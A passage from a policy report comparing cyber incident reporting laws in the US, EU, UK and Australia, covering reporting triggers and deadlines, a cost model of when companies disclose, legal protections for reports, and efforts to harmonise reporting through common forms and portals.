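| Formal determination | Thursday 11 June, 09:00 | Sunday 14 June, 09:00 |

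Suppose the formal determination comes ten days after discovery, and the law counts from the determination. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would bring the report forward by two days, while keeping 72 hours but counting from discovery would bring it forward by ten.

The table places awareness after reasonable belief because it uses the EU's definition of awareness for digital providers. Under a law that does not define awareness, the clock could start at the first alert. In some intrusions, the NIS2 clock would start before the CIRCIA clock, because a company under NIS2 needs to be certain only that the incident could cause severe harm, while one under CIRCIA must believe that substantial harm has occurred.

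Starting the reporting clock at discovery produces the earliest reports but also the most false alarms, since a large company may receive many odd alerts in a week. "Discovery" is also less precise than it seems, and some US defence contractors stretched it to mean something close to a formal determination.

A formal determination produces fewer false alarms and leaves a clear record, but it lets the company control when the reporting period starts. Marotta and Madnick note that a company can take weeks to analyse an attack before deciding whether it is material to investors. If the company decides not to report, another company that might consider the same kind of attack very serious would get no warning.

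The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) describes how some financial authorities have dealt with this delay by informally telling firms to report incidents that might become material, without waiting for them to reach the threshold. The authorities get earlier reports, but firms then have to follow an unwritten rule that differs from the written one.

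Reasonable belief is probably the best of the four triggers for a warning system. CISA expects a company to form this belief within hours in most cases, and says technical experts rather than executives should generally do the analysis. A victim who finds a ransom note on a locked system may form it immediately. Some companies wanted the clock to start only when they had confirmed an incident, but CISA considers reasonable belief a much lower standard than confirmation. The National Law Review explains that a company would have to report even if it had not confirmed the cause.

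Reasonable belief leaves no obvious record, so a regulator who suspected the power company of reporting late would have to work out from emails and support tickets what its engineers knew on Monday afternoon. CISA's proposal would help by requiring the company to do its preliminary analysis as soon as reasonably practicable, so it could not put off the deadline by leaving the alert unread.

### The case for speed and the case for waiting

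Short deadlines are most useful when an attack is still spreading. Suppose criminals have broken into a software supplier and are using it to enter the systems of ten more customers each day. If the first victim reports after 24 hours instead of 72, the CSIRT could warn up to 20 other customers before the criminals reach them, provided the victim can identify the supplier within a day and the CSIRT acts quickly. If the criminals attack every customer on the same night, both deadlines are too long.

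A 24-hour reporting deadline would have been too slow to stop the initial spread of the WannaCry ransomware, which travelled around the world within a day in May 2017. Marotta and Madnick suggest that timely reporting could have been crucial in that attack because it would have helped organisations find and repair the flaw, but Microsoft had already published a repair two months earlier.

Regulators may also need early reports for reasons other than warning companies. A bank's failure can spread to other banks, and the Financial Stability Board notes that authorities may have to reassure the public before confidence falls. According to Skadden, the 2023 US report recommended a 72-hour deadline for most incidents but recognised that some threats to national security or public health might require a shorter one.

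These arguments support fast reporting in general, but not a 72-hour deadline over a 48-hour one. One of seven industry representatives at a September 2025 GAO panel suggested measuring whether the shorter deadline brings any economic benefit. Agencies could start by checking how many warnings from past reports would still have been useful a day later.

The strongest argument for waiting is that the people who know the facts are also trying to stop the attack. The Financial Stability Board worked with a large international bank to count what it would have to do in the first 72 hours of an incident that affected all its jurisdictions:

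- telephone at least five authorities
- write between 7 and 13 reports
- complete 12 to 14 initial forms
- enter details in five to nine online portals.

The bank's incident responders would have to check each report as the facts changed. NYU's *Lessons from The Financial Stability Board's Report on Cyber Incident Reporting* adds that companies cannot easily hire more people, because the world is short of about 3.4 million security professionals.

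Much of this burden comes from the number and length of the reports rather than the deadline. A five-minute phone call within 24 hours may distract responders less than a long form due within 72 hours.

Early reports are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose the power company blames the wrong remote-access product, and 300 other companies each spend ten hours checking it. They would waste 3,000 hours and might take the next warning less seriously. The CSIRT can reduce this risk by checking the claim against other reports and saying how certain it is, but both steps take time.

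### Does staged reporting solve the problem?

Staged reporting is the usual compromise, and the Financial Stability Board recommends it to financial authorities. The main regimes adopt it to different degrees.

| Regime | Threshold type | Clock trigger | First deadline | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CIRCIA (proposed) | Actual harm, or access through a supplier | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | No fixed date, but updates until resolved |
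| EU NIS2 | Actual or potential harm, with numbers for digital providers | Awareness | 24 hours | One month after the 72-hour notification |
| EU DORA | Critical service affected, plus a malicious break-in or fixed numbers | Classification as major | 4 hours | One month after the latest intermediate report |
| UK (current rules) | Actual harm to continuity, often with numbers | Awareness | 72 hours | No separate stage |
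| Australia | Actual or likely harm, at two levels | Awareness | 12 or 72 hours | Written follow-up to a phone report |
| India | Incident type | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | No fixed date |
| US defence contractors | Actual or potential harm, with no minimum | Discovery | 72 hours | None |
| US pipelines | Incident type, with a catch-all | Identification | 24 hours | Missing details within 24 hours of obtaining them |
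| US banks | Actual or likely material disruption | Determination | 36 hours | None |
| US phone outages | Fixed numbers | Discovery | 2 hours for most companies | 30 days |

Staged reporting reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy only if the first report is short and the later ones arrive. CISA's proposed first report is long, though Fein and colleagues think the agency may shorten it.

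CISA would let a company use a supplemental report to explain that an incident was not reportable after all. That should make companies more willing to report early.

Follow-up reports need a deadline or an official who will ask for them. Few of the defence contractors' reports that GAO examined had a follow-up. Under NIS2's one-month deadline, an authority can at least see when a report is missing. CIRCIA's duty to send updates "promptly" would be harder to check, because only the company knows when it has learned something new.

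NIS2's early warning is suitably short, but it contains too little for a CSIRT to warn anyone about a particular flaw or supplier. To get those details, the CSIRT has to wait for the 72-hour notification or ask the company when sending its initial feedback.

Asking companies for information takes staff, and Schmitz-Berndt cites estimates that NIS2 would multiply the number of covered entities by between seven and 40. It would help if the early warning also asked which outside product or supplier, if any, the company thinks the attackers used. Some answers would be wrong and many would be blank, but if three companies named the same supplier on the same day, the CSIRT would know to call that supplier first.

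## How do penalties, legal protections and feedback change what gets reported?

A company that discovers an intruder often knows about the attack before any regulator does and can choose whether to report it. Reporting takes staff time and may bring investigators, lawsuits and bad publicity, all of which the company avoids if it stays silent and nobody finds out.

### The operator's choice

Let *D* be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, *S* the penalty for hiding it, and *a* the chance that the authorities discover a hidden incident. A company that cares only about money will report if disclosure costs less than the expected penalty:

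*D* < *a* × *S*

Suppose disclosure would cost a utility $200,000, the penalty is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is only $100,000, so the utility does not report the incident.

This version makes silence look slightly too attractive. If the authorities discover the incident, the utility will probably suffer the cost of disclosure as well as the penalty. Silence therefore costs it *a* × (*D* + *S*), or $120,000, which is still less than $200,000. It will report only if

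*a* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *S*)

For a company with disclosure costs of $200,000, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty for hiding an incident | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 91% |
| $200,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | 17% |
| $10 million | 2% |

The penalty in the formula is the one the company expects, which may be far below the legal maximum. The chance of discovery also depends on the attack. Customers notice when a service fails, and ransomware gangs often publish their victims' names, but spies try to leave no trace. Penalties are therefore least effective at getting companies to report silent intrusions, and most effective for incidents the authorities would probably have heard about anyway.

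### Laube and Böhme's model

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) derived the second formula from a model of two identical companies and a regulator. The companies' systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it finds. A report lets the regulator advise the other company, which makes the breach less likely to spread, but the reporting company gets nothing in return.

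The model assumes that companies miss 20 per cent of breaches. If the authority could prevent half of the spread with complete information, it would prevent only 40 per cent even if both companies reported every breach they found.

The regulator audits companies at random. If a company has an unreported breach, an audit always finds it but cannot show whether the company hid it or never noticed it, so the regulator penalises the company in either case.

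Without audits, no penalty is large enough to make a company report, because the chance of discovery is zero. If the penalty equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 staff in 2012, so applying the rule to all of them at that penalty would have taken more than 40,000 audits in each period.

With a larger fine, regulators can audit fewer companies, but each company they penalise loses more. If disclosure costs €1 million, a €1 million fine requires a 50 per cent audit rate, while a €9 million fine requires only 10 per cent. A company that had honestly missed a breach would have an expected cost of €1 million in both cases. But under the larger fine, one such company in ten would lose €10 million, including the disclosure costs, and the others would lose nothing.

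In the model, a duty to report, backed by audits, reduces total costs when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches and the authority makes good use of reports. Otherwise, the duty can cost companies more than it saves them. The journal version, Laube and Böhme (2016), also concludes that regulators may struggle to find a penalty that makes the duty worthwhile, even under optimistic assumptions about how much reports help.

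The model inflates its estimate of total costs by counting fines as a loss to society, although the government receives the money, and lowers it by leaving out the cost of carrying out audits.

The estimate that 40,000 audits are needed is also too pessimistic, because authorities can learn about breaches in other ways, such as from whistleblowers or the victim list that the FBI obtained from Hive. Investigators can also sometimes tell whether a company hid a breach or didn't know about it. In South Korea, they established that KT's staff had known about the malware on its servers.

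Most real reporting duties start only when a company notices or believes that an incident has happened. This avoids punishing companies for honest ignorance, but it also gives them a reason not to look hard for incidents. The model's harsher rule removes that reason, but may lead companies to put too much effort into detection. Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), a companion model, predicts that companies with a duty to report will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although enforcement can shift some of that spending towards prevention.

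### CIRCIA's subpoena and Europe's fines

CIRCIA sets no fine for missing a reporting deadline. Its enforcement provisions, in the U.S. Code, instead give CISA a series of steps:

1. If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report, for example because of a news story, the director may ask the company for information.
2. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide the information.
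3. If the company does not comply, the director may ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

A company that answers CISA's first request for information gets the same legal protections as one that reported on time, but a company that waits for the subpoena can lose the most important one. If CISA's director decides that the answers to the subpoena may justify regulatory action or a criminal prosecution, the agency can pass them to the regulator or the Attorney General to use against the company.

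CIRCIA therefore gives companies a strong reason to answer CISA but only a weak one to contact it first. A company that hides an incident and then answers CISA's first request faces no penalty under CIRCIA. With *S* at zero, the formula requires a 100 per cent chance of discovery. Switzerland's law has the same weakness because it guarantees a warning before a fine.

The gentler approach suits a law with a vague reporting threshold. Before issuing a request or subpoena, CISA's director must consider how hard it was to tell whether the incident had to be reported. CISA must also publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year.

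Under NIS2, authorities can fine a company for failing to report an incident. If disclosure would cost an essential entity €2 million, and being found out would bring that cost plus a €10 million fine, reporting would be worthwhile at a 17 per cent chance of discovery. If the company expected a fine of only €500,000, the chance of discovery would have to be 80 per cent. NIS2 also allows fines for poor security, so a company may worry that its report will provide evidence for one.

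### How a use restriction changes the calculation

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company €1 million in staff time and damage to its reputation, plus an average of €1 million in fines for the weak defences the report revealed. The penalty for hiding the incident is €5 million. A use restriction would stop the authorities from using the report to fine the company, but would not protect a company caught hiding an incident.

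| | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught hiding | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use restriction | €2 million | €7 million | 29% |
| Use restriction | €1 million | €7 million | 14% |

Restricting how incident reports can be used halves the chance of discovery needed to give companies a reason to report. To achieve the same result with penalties alone, the government would have to raise the fine for hiding an incident from €5 million to €12 million.

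### What each protection covers

According to the U.S. Code, CIRCIA bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information they obtained "solely" from a company's report to CISA to regulate or penalise that company. A regulator that learns the same facts from a whistleblower can still act on them. The restriction also does not apply if the regulator expressly accepts reports to CISA instead of requiring a separate report, so a company that avoids a second report may lose this protection. Governments may still use reports to develop new security rules and to prosecute the attackers.

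Reports under CIRCIA are exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. Without this exemption, a journalist, competitor or attacker could use those laws to request a description of the victim's defences.

CIRCIA also preserves legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential. A company can lose privilege by showing those communications to an outsider, but under CIRCIA, reporting to CISA does not waive it. The company can therefore report what its lawyers' investigation found with less risk of having to give that investigation to its opponents in court.

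Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and courts cannot admit as evidence the report or drafts prepared solely for it. But if patients sue a hospital after an attack, they can still seek its server logs and any forensic study it commissioned for its own repairs.

NIS2 offers much less legal protection. Under Article 23, "the mere act of notification" must not increase the company's liability, but the article does not require authorities to ignore what the report reveals (European Union, 2022). Under a separate article, voluntary reports must not lead to obligations the company would not otherwise have had, though police can still investigate crimes (European Union, 2022).

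Australia's limited-use rule strongly protects information that victims volunteer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD’s role in cyber security* (2024) explains that the agency may not give a regulator this information for an investigation or enforcement action against the victim. If a regulator asks about an incident, the agency refers the regulator to the victim and will not confirm that the incident occurred. Courts cannot compel the agency's staff to testify about the information. The protection has no time limit, but it ends if the information lawfully becomes public.

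The rule does not protect mandatory incident reports. If a water utility reports within 12 hours that its pumps have failed, that report is unprotected, but extra technical details it volunteers can be protected. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep the mandatory report short, and a cautious company may not volunteer the rest. The exception is ransom payment reports, which are mandatory but protected, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s Cyber Security Bill 2024*.

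The Directorate had asked for help with a decline in reporting. In a submission to parliament, described by Cyber Daily, it said that reports had become fewer and less detailed, especially from critical infrastructure operators. It partly blamed companies for checking what the rules required before deciding what to share. This explanation is plausible, but Cyber Daily gives no figures and the Directorate had an interest in the new protection.

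### Do these protections shield negligent companies?

The main objection to giving legal protection to companies that report incidents is that a company could neglect its defences, lose its customers' data and then protect itself by reporting. The more serious the negligence, the more the protection would be worth.

The usual reply is that the restrictions apply only to the report, not the underlying facts. The Directorate says that limited use is not a "safe harbour" from legal liability, and regulators can still use their own powers to demand information from the company. Under CIRCIA, a company's opponents in court can still seek its ordinary records.

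This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator cannot ask about an incident it does not know about. If the helping agency will not confirm the incident and nobody else knows about it, a negligent company may escape punishment.

Whether it is acceptable to restrict regulators from using a company's report against it depends on how many companies would report without that protection. Suppose 100 negligent companies suffer breaches. Without the restriction, 40 report and the regulator can use all 40 reports. With it, 70 report, but the regulator has to find its own evidence. The government gains 30 chances to warn other companies and loses up to 40 easy enforcement cases. This is probably a good exchange for an agency whose main purpose is to warn others, but it would be a poor one if nearly all the companies would have reported anyway.

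### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies immunity from some lawsuits and from antitrust law when they voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as a malicious website, with the government or each other. Antitrust law might otherwise treat cooperation between competitors as collusion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that this sharing is continuous and goes both ways between companies and the government, as well as between companies, while CIRCIA reports would be occasional and go only to the government. The two laws are meant to work together.

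The 2015 law has lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It then lapsed until 3 February, when a funding law renewed it until 30 September 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that this renewal was retroactive to the original expiry. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have known that Congress would do this.

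DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a further short-term funding bill had extended the information-sharing law to 11 December 2026, so in early December it was in force but days from expiring again. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies.

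The lapses may have done less damage than supporters of the law feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from sharing. The alliance's members were already committed to sharing, so his experience is weak evidence about companies that were still undecided.

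### Should the agency that helps victims also punish them?

Victims are likely to be less candid with an office that can fine them. Australia gives the job of helping victims to the Australian Signals Directorate, which stresses that it is not a regulator. With the victim's consent, it can forward a mandatory report to the regulator, which saves the victim some work.

Under CIRCIA, CISA would help victims and could also subpoena them. In some EU countries, victims report directly to the authority that can fine them.

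Separating the office that helps with incidents from the regulator has drawbacks. A small country may not have enough specialists for two offices, and a regulator that never sees reports may not notice that a whole industry has the same weakness. Separation also achieves little if the office that helps has to pass everything to the regulator.

A legal restriction on using reports as evidence is hard to enforce if the same staff read the reports and inspect companies. An inspector who has read a report could schedule a routine inspection a few months later and "discover" the same weakness, and the company would struggle to prove that the evidence came solely from its report. The best arrangement is probably to combine the restriction with separate staff, and to give regulators summaries that do not name the victims.

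### What if attackers steal the reports?

Speakers at CISA's town halls warned that its database of reports would be a target. If CISA received 72 reports a day and each described a flaw that took 30 days to repair, the database would contain about 2,160 unrepaired flaws at any time.

CIRCIA requires CISA to protect reports to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, whose compromise could cause serious harm. A stricter standard exists for systems whose compromise could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The moderate standard may be enough for one company's report, but a collection of reports covering power, water and hospitals is much more valuable to a hostile government.

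CISA could reduce the risk from leaks by keeping less information. Victims would have to preserve the evidence anyway, so CISA could ask for the most sensitive details only when analysts needed them. It could also delete descriptions of weaknesses once the victim had repaired them. Both measures would make disclosure less risky for companies that worry about leaks, though analysts would have less material for studying old attacks.

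### What companies get back

Useful help reduces the net cost of reporting. In the first example, reporting would cost the utility $200,000, and staying silent would cost it an expected $120,000. If the agency's advice saved the utility $100,000 in repairs, the net cost of reporting would fall to $100,000, and the utility would report without the government having to raise the penalty or find more hidden incidents.

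NIS2 comes closest to promising such help. The CSIRT or competent authority must reply to an early warning without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. But early warnings contain so little information that the first reply may be little more than an acknowledgement and some questions. An overloaded authority can also miss the 24-hour target, since it applies only "where possible".

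CIRCIA puts more emphasis on warning other companies and sets no similar deadline for replying to the company that reported. The reporting company benefits mainly from warnings based on other companies' reports, which it would receive even if it had not reported.

Helping companies also costs the agency money. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and funding. If companies notice that they are getting less help in return, those that can probably hide an incident will have less reason to report it.

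## Can one incident be handled with one report?

Suppose a pipeline company listed on a US stock exchange carries jet fuel to an air base under a defence contract. One of its office servers holds restricted plans of the base's fuel system. The company's German subsidiary runs a fuel terminal on the same network. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, staff find ransomware on the server.

By 11:00 the attack has spread and the company has shut the pipeline. At noon the German terminal stops working too. At 15:00 on Tuesday, investigators discover that the attackers have copied the personal records of German staff and customers. The company pays the ransom at 10:00 on Wednesday, and on Thursday its managers decide that the attack is material to investors. For simplicity, all times are in the same time zone.

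| Due | Report | Recipient | Clock trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December, 09:00 | Pipeline incident report | CISA | Staff identify the incident, Monday 09:00 | In force, if TSA has told the company its pipeline is critical |
| Tuesday 8 December, 12:00 | NIS2 early warning | German cybersecurity authority | The subsidiary becomes aware, Monday 12:00 | In force |
| Thursday 10 December, 09:00 | Defence contract report | DC3 | Discovery, Monday 09:00 | In force, because the server held covered defense information |
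| Thursday 10 December, 11:00 | CIRCIA report on the attack and the ransom payment | CISA | Reasonable belief, Monday 11:00 | Pending |
| Thursday 10 December, 12:00 | NIS2 notification | German cybersecurity authority | The subsidiary becomes aware, Monday 12:00 | In force |
| Friday 11 December, 15:00 | Data breach report under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR | German data protection authority | The company learns of the breach, Tuesday 15:00 | Conditional on a risk to the people concerned |
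| Wednesday 16 December | Form 8-K | The public | Managers decide the attack is material, Thursday | Conditional on that decision |
| Sunday 10 January | NIS2 final report | German cybersecurity authority | The company sends the NIS2 notification, Thursday | In force |

The company owes seven documents to four authorities and the public, with five due by Friday afternoon, and CIRCIA would add an eighth. If the attackers took Americans' records, the company might also have to notify people under US state laws. If it holds a security clearance and suspects espionage, it might also have to notify the defence counterintelligence agency.

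### How much overlap is there?

Congress foresaw the problem and created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council through CIRCIA to align federal rules. A September 2023 Department of Homeland Security report based on the council's work listed 52 federal reporting requirements, 45 in force and seven proposed.

In July 2026, GAO counted 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements. Of these, 48 require private companies to report incidents to a total of 27 agencies. GAO and the earlier report used different methods, so their counts do not show whether the number of rules has grown since 2023. GAO generally counted each part of the federal code as one regulation, and it warns that another team might not reproduce its results exactly.

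A company does not necessarily have to report under every regulation in its sector. GAO counts 15 incident reporting regulations for financial services, the most of any sector. Three of these are the same 36-hour bank rule, which three regulators adopted, and a bank normally reports to only one of them. Four more come from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has separate rules for different kinds of trading and clearing business.

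In other ways, the count is too low. GAO does not treat the FCC's outage rule as a cyber incident requirement, although a cyberattack that cuts off enough phones would trigger it. The count also excludes state and foreign laws. Regulations on GAO's list require only three of the seven documents the pipeline company already owes.

GAO calls the duplication "potential" because it compared types of requirements. It did not check whether a company has to report the same facts twice, or measure what that costs.

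GAO also asked companies about the burden in September 2025, when it convened a panel of seven representatives, each from a different sector. Their views broadly matched those of GAO's May 2025 panels. Participants said incident reporting was often duplicative, and one wanted to spend time responding to an incident "instead of checking boxes". A few said agencies wanted different amounts of detail by different deadlines. One participant already had to report to a regulator within an hour and expected CIRCIA to require another report within 72 hours.

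Several panellists said small organisations often lack the expertise to deal with reporting requirements. A few said large ones face competing rules in different jurisdictions. These seven people are not a neutral sample because they bear the reporting burden themselves, and the panel found the overall effect hard to estimate.

### Four ways to reduce the work

| Remedy | What it would do for the pipeline company | What would remain |
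|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Let it decide once whether the attack is reportable and when the clock started | Every report |
| Common forms | Let it write the shared facts once | Separate submissions and deadlines |
| One portal | Let it send everything through one channel | Different questions and deadlines, unless the laws also change |
| Mutual recognition | Let a report to one authority count for another | Questions that only one authority asks |

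The 2023 Homeland Security report made eight recommendations. The main one was a model definition, under which an incident is reportable if it leads to any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- disruption of the company's operations, or a significant adverse effect on them
- unauthorised access to the personal information of a significant number of people
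- possible disruption of other critical infrastructure.

The report's standard 72-hour deadline would start when a company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. If every US agency in the example used these terms, all the company's US deadlines except the one for disclosure to investors would fall at 11:00 on Thursday.

That would help the company's lawyers more than its engineers, who would still have to fill in several forms. The Homeland Security report therefore also recommended that agencies adopt a model form, or at least a common set of questions, and look into a single portal. It recommended that Congress remove legal barriers, since an agency cannot adopt a model deadline if a statute sets a different one.

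Progress has been slow. According to GAO, the department had not reported by May 2026 what it had done about the recommendations. A forum where regulators discussed harmonisation had been inactive since late 2024. A national cyber strategy issued in March 2026 promised to streamline regulations, but by July the White House had published no plan for carrying it out.

The financial sector has gone furthest in developing a common reporting form. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard set of questions for reporting operational incidents, including cyberattacks. It covers who is reporting, what happened, what the effects were and how the incident ended. Authorities can adopt all or part of it, and a machine-readable version lets software move answers between systems.

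FIRE is most useful to a bank that operates in many countries, because governments don't have to agree on one portal for it to work. The bank could store its answers once and send each authority the ones that authority requires. But adoption is voluntary, and the bank saves little work if half its regulators keep their own forms or interpret the same question differently.

### CIRCIA's agreements between agencies

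CIRCIA's exemption for companies that have already reported to another federal agency is a form of mutual recognition. It would spare them the second report entirely, but CISA and the other agency need an agreement that gets the information to CISA in time.

That could be hard for the defence contract report. The pipeline company must report to DC3 by 09:00 on Thursday, and its CIRCIA deadline is 11:00. If it used all its time, DC3 would have two hours to pass the report to CISA. If the company had formed its reasonable belief as soon as it discovered the incident, DC3 would have no time. An agreement would therefore need either an automatic transfer or an earlier deadline for reporting to the first agency.

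The bank rule fits even less well. Suppose a bank reasonably believes at 11:00 on Monday that a substantial incident has occurred, but does not determine until 11:00 on Wednesday that it must notify its regulator. Its 36 hours to notify the regulator would end at 23:00 on Thursday, 12 hours after the CIRCIA deadline. The notice might also lack information that CISA needs. GAO notes that CISA has nevertheless said it will explore a single report for the financial sector.

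Pipelines should be easier because their reports already go to CISA. If the two agencies agreed, the company could file a short notice on Tuesday to satisfy TSA, then complete it by Thursday to satisfy CIRCIA.

Electricity companies can combine two reports in one Department of Energy form, but they have to check for themselves that the form reaches the other recipients. An agreement under CIRCIA should specify who is responsible if the transfer of a report fails, because otherwise a careful company will still send the second report.

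### The European dispute over a single portal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. ENISA would run the portal, where companies could meet several reporting duties at once. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

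The portal would forward each NIS2 report to the right national authority but leave the directive's triggers, contents and deadlines unchanged, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Commission did propose easing the GDPR by giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and requiring a report only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The pipeline company's data breach report would then be due on Saturday instead of Friday, and wouldn't be required at all if a high risk was unlikely.

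In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the portal a positive step but said that simplification "cannot stop at the portal". It also wanted the portal to take reports under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had left out.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the plan in March 2026. In a joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), they warned that one portal would gather information about the vulnerabilities of companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. An attack on it could threaten national security, and a failure could interrupt reporting across the EU.

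The Commission had already answered part of this objection in February. Its slides, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describe designs in which ENISA would store no reports centrally and the portal would connect to existing national systems. Such designs would make the portal a much less valuable target, though an attacker who controlled it might still read reports as they passed through.

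Decentralised storage creates a different problem. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how authorities in other affected countries would see a report that stays in Luxembourg. If ENISA retrieves it for them, ENISA will hold a copy after all. Luxembourg supported the portal on condition that it worked with national tools and left follow-up to national authorities.

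The six governments also objected that reporting should remain the sole responsibility of member states, and that victims trusted national CSIRTs because of relationships built up over years. Trust matters most to small companies, which may need the CSIRT to help them as well as acknowledge their report. This is a weaker argument against a portal that only forwards reports, since the CSIRT could still call the victim as soon as a report arrived.

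The most persuasive argument against an EU portal was that most companies operate in only one or a few member states. A French portal could serve a hospital in Lyon just as well, but a company with subsidiaries in ten countries would gain a lot from an EU portal because it would otherwise have to use ten portals during an attack.

The Commission's cost estimates favour the EU portal:

| | One EU portal | One national portal | 27 national portals |
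|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | €6 million, plus €500,000 for each additional law | €150,000 to €1.5 million | About €4 million to €41 million |
| Staff | 8 | 2 to 4 | 54 to 108 |

The last column multiplies the national estimate by 27. It overstates the extra spending because some countries already have portals. But the national figures cover only two or three laws each, and the Commission says more complex systems could cost more. The EU figure leaves out what governments would spend on connecting their own systems. These sums are small compared with the value of the time that thousands of companies could save or waste.

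### The Council's compromise and Parliament's delay

By the end of May, the country chairing the Council's talks had dropped the EU portal. Its compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), would require each member state to set up a national entry point. ENISA would run a website explaining what to report and where, much as the six governments had suggested. The national entry points would have to be interoperable, so that governments could make cross-border reporting easier later.

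The Council of the EU was due to agree its position in June but postponed the decision after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. It announced an agreement on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The agreed position keeps the national entry points and the EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

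*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections Rudl describes mostly concern online tracking, so the vote is weak evidence about support for national portals.

The Commission's and the Council's plans would work almost equally well for the pipeline company. Its only EU subsidiary is in Germany, so a German portal that accepted both NIS2 and GDPR reports would save it as much work as a European one.

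Parliament has not yet agreed its position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December that divisions within the centre-right EPP, the largest political group, had paused the talks in Parliament. There will be no deal by the end of 2026, the deadline EU leaders had asked for.

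Even after a deal, companies would have to wait to use ENISA's portal. The Commission's plan gave the agency 18 months to build and test it, or up to 24 if the first version proved unreliable. If Parliament revived that plan and the law took effect on 1 July 2027, companies would start using the portal between January and July 2029.

Common forms can arrive sooner because they work with any portal. In its February slides, the Commission called for common templates for NIS2 reports, aligned as far as possible with those for finance and data protection, and common templates followed in May 2026. Even the six governments that opposed the portal wanted templates, deadlines and definitions to match more closely. A company with subsidiaries in ten countries would find ten portals much less of a burden if they all used the same form.

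### Do regulators need different facts?

The main argument against full harmonisation is that authorities use reports for different purposes. DC3 wants to know which defence programme the attack affected. A data protection authority wants to know how many people's records the attackers took, and investors want to know the cost.

This is a good argument against one identical report for everyone, but a much weaker one against a shared set of core questions. All the recipients in the example need to know who was attacked, when, and roughly what happened. CISA, DC3 and the German cybersecurity authority also want much of the same technical evidence. The company could answer the shared questions once and add a short annex for each authority.

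How much a shared core form with annexes reduces the work depends on how many questions overlap. Suppose four authorities each ask 30 questions, which requires 120 answers. If 20 of the questions are the same, the shared form would cut the total to 60. If only five are the same, the total would fall to 105. GAO did not compare the forms question by question, but a small team could probably do so in a few weeks and find out how much agencies could simplify without giving up any information.

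A shared core would also make corrections easier. If the pipeline company later finds that it named the wrong software flaw, it could correct one record instead of several reports. At present, an authority that misses a correction may warn other companies about the wrong product.

Thresholds are harder to combine. TSA requires pipeline operators to report malware on a single office computer, while the Homeland Security report's model definition would cover only incidents that cause a substantial loss or some other serious effect. TSA would stop receiving reports of smaller incidents if it adopted the model, but applying TSA's threshold to every sector would make companies report many trivial ones. Separate thresholds are reasonable if TSA can show that it uses the reports of smaller incidents.

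Deadlines are easier to reconcile, because several authorities can accept the same report at each stage. With CIRCIA in force, the pipeline company could file one short notice with CISA and the German cybersecurity authority by 09:00 on Tuesday. It could then send a full report to both of them and DC3 by 09:00 on Thursday, with an annex for the data protection authority. It would file the Form 8-K and the final report separately afterwards.

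| Arrangement | Documents the company sends |
|---|---|
| Current rules plus CIRCIA | 8 |
| The US and the EU each combine their own reports | 6 |
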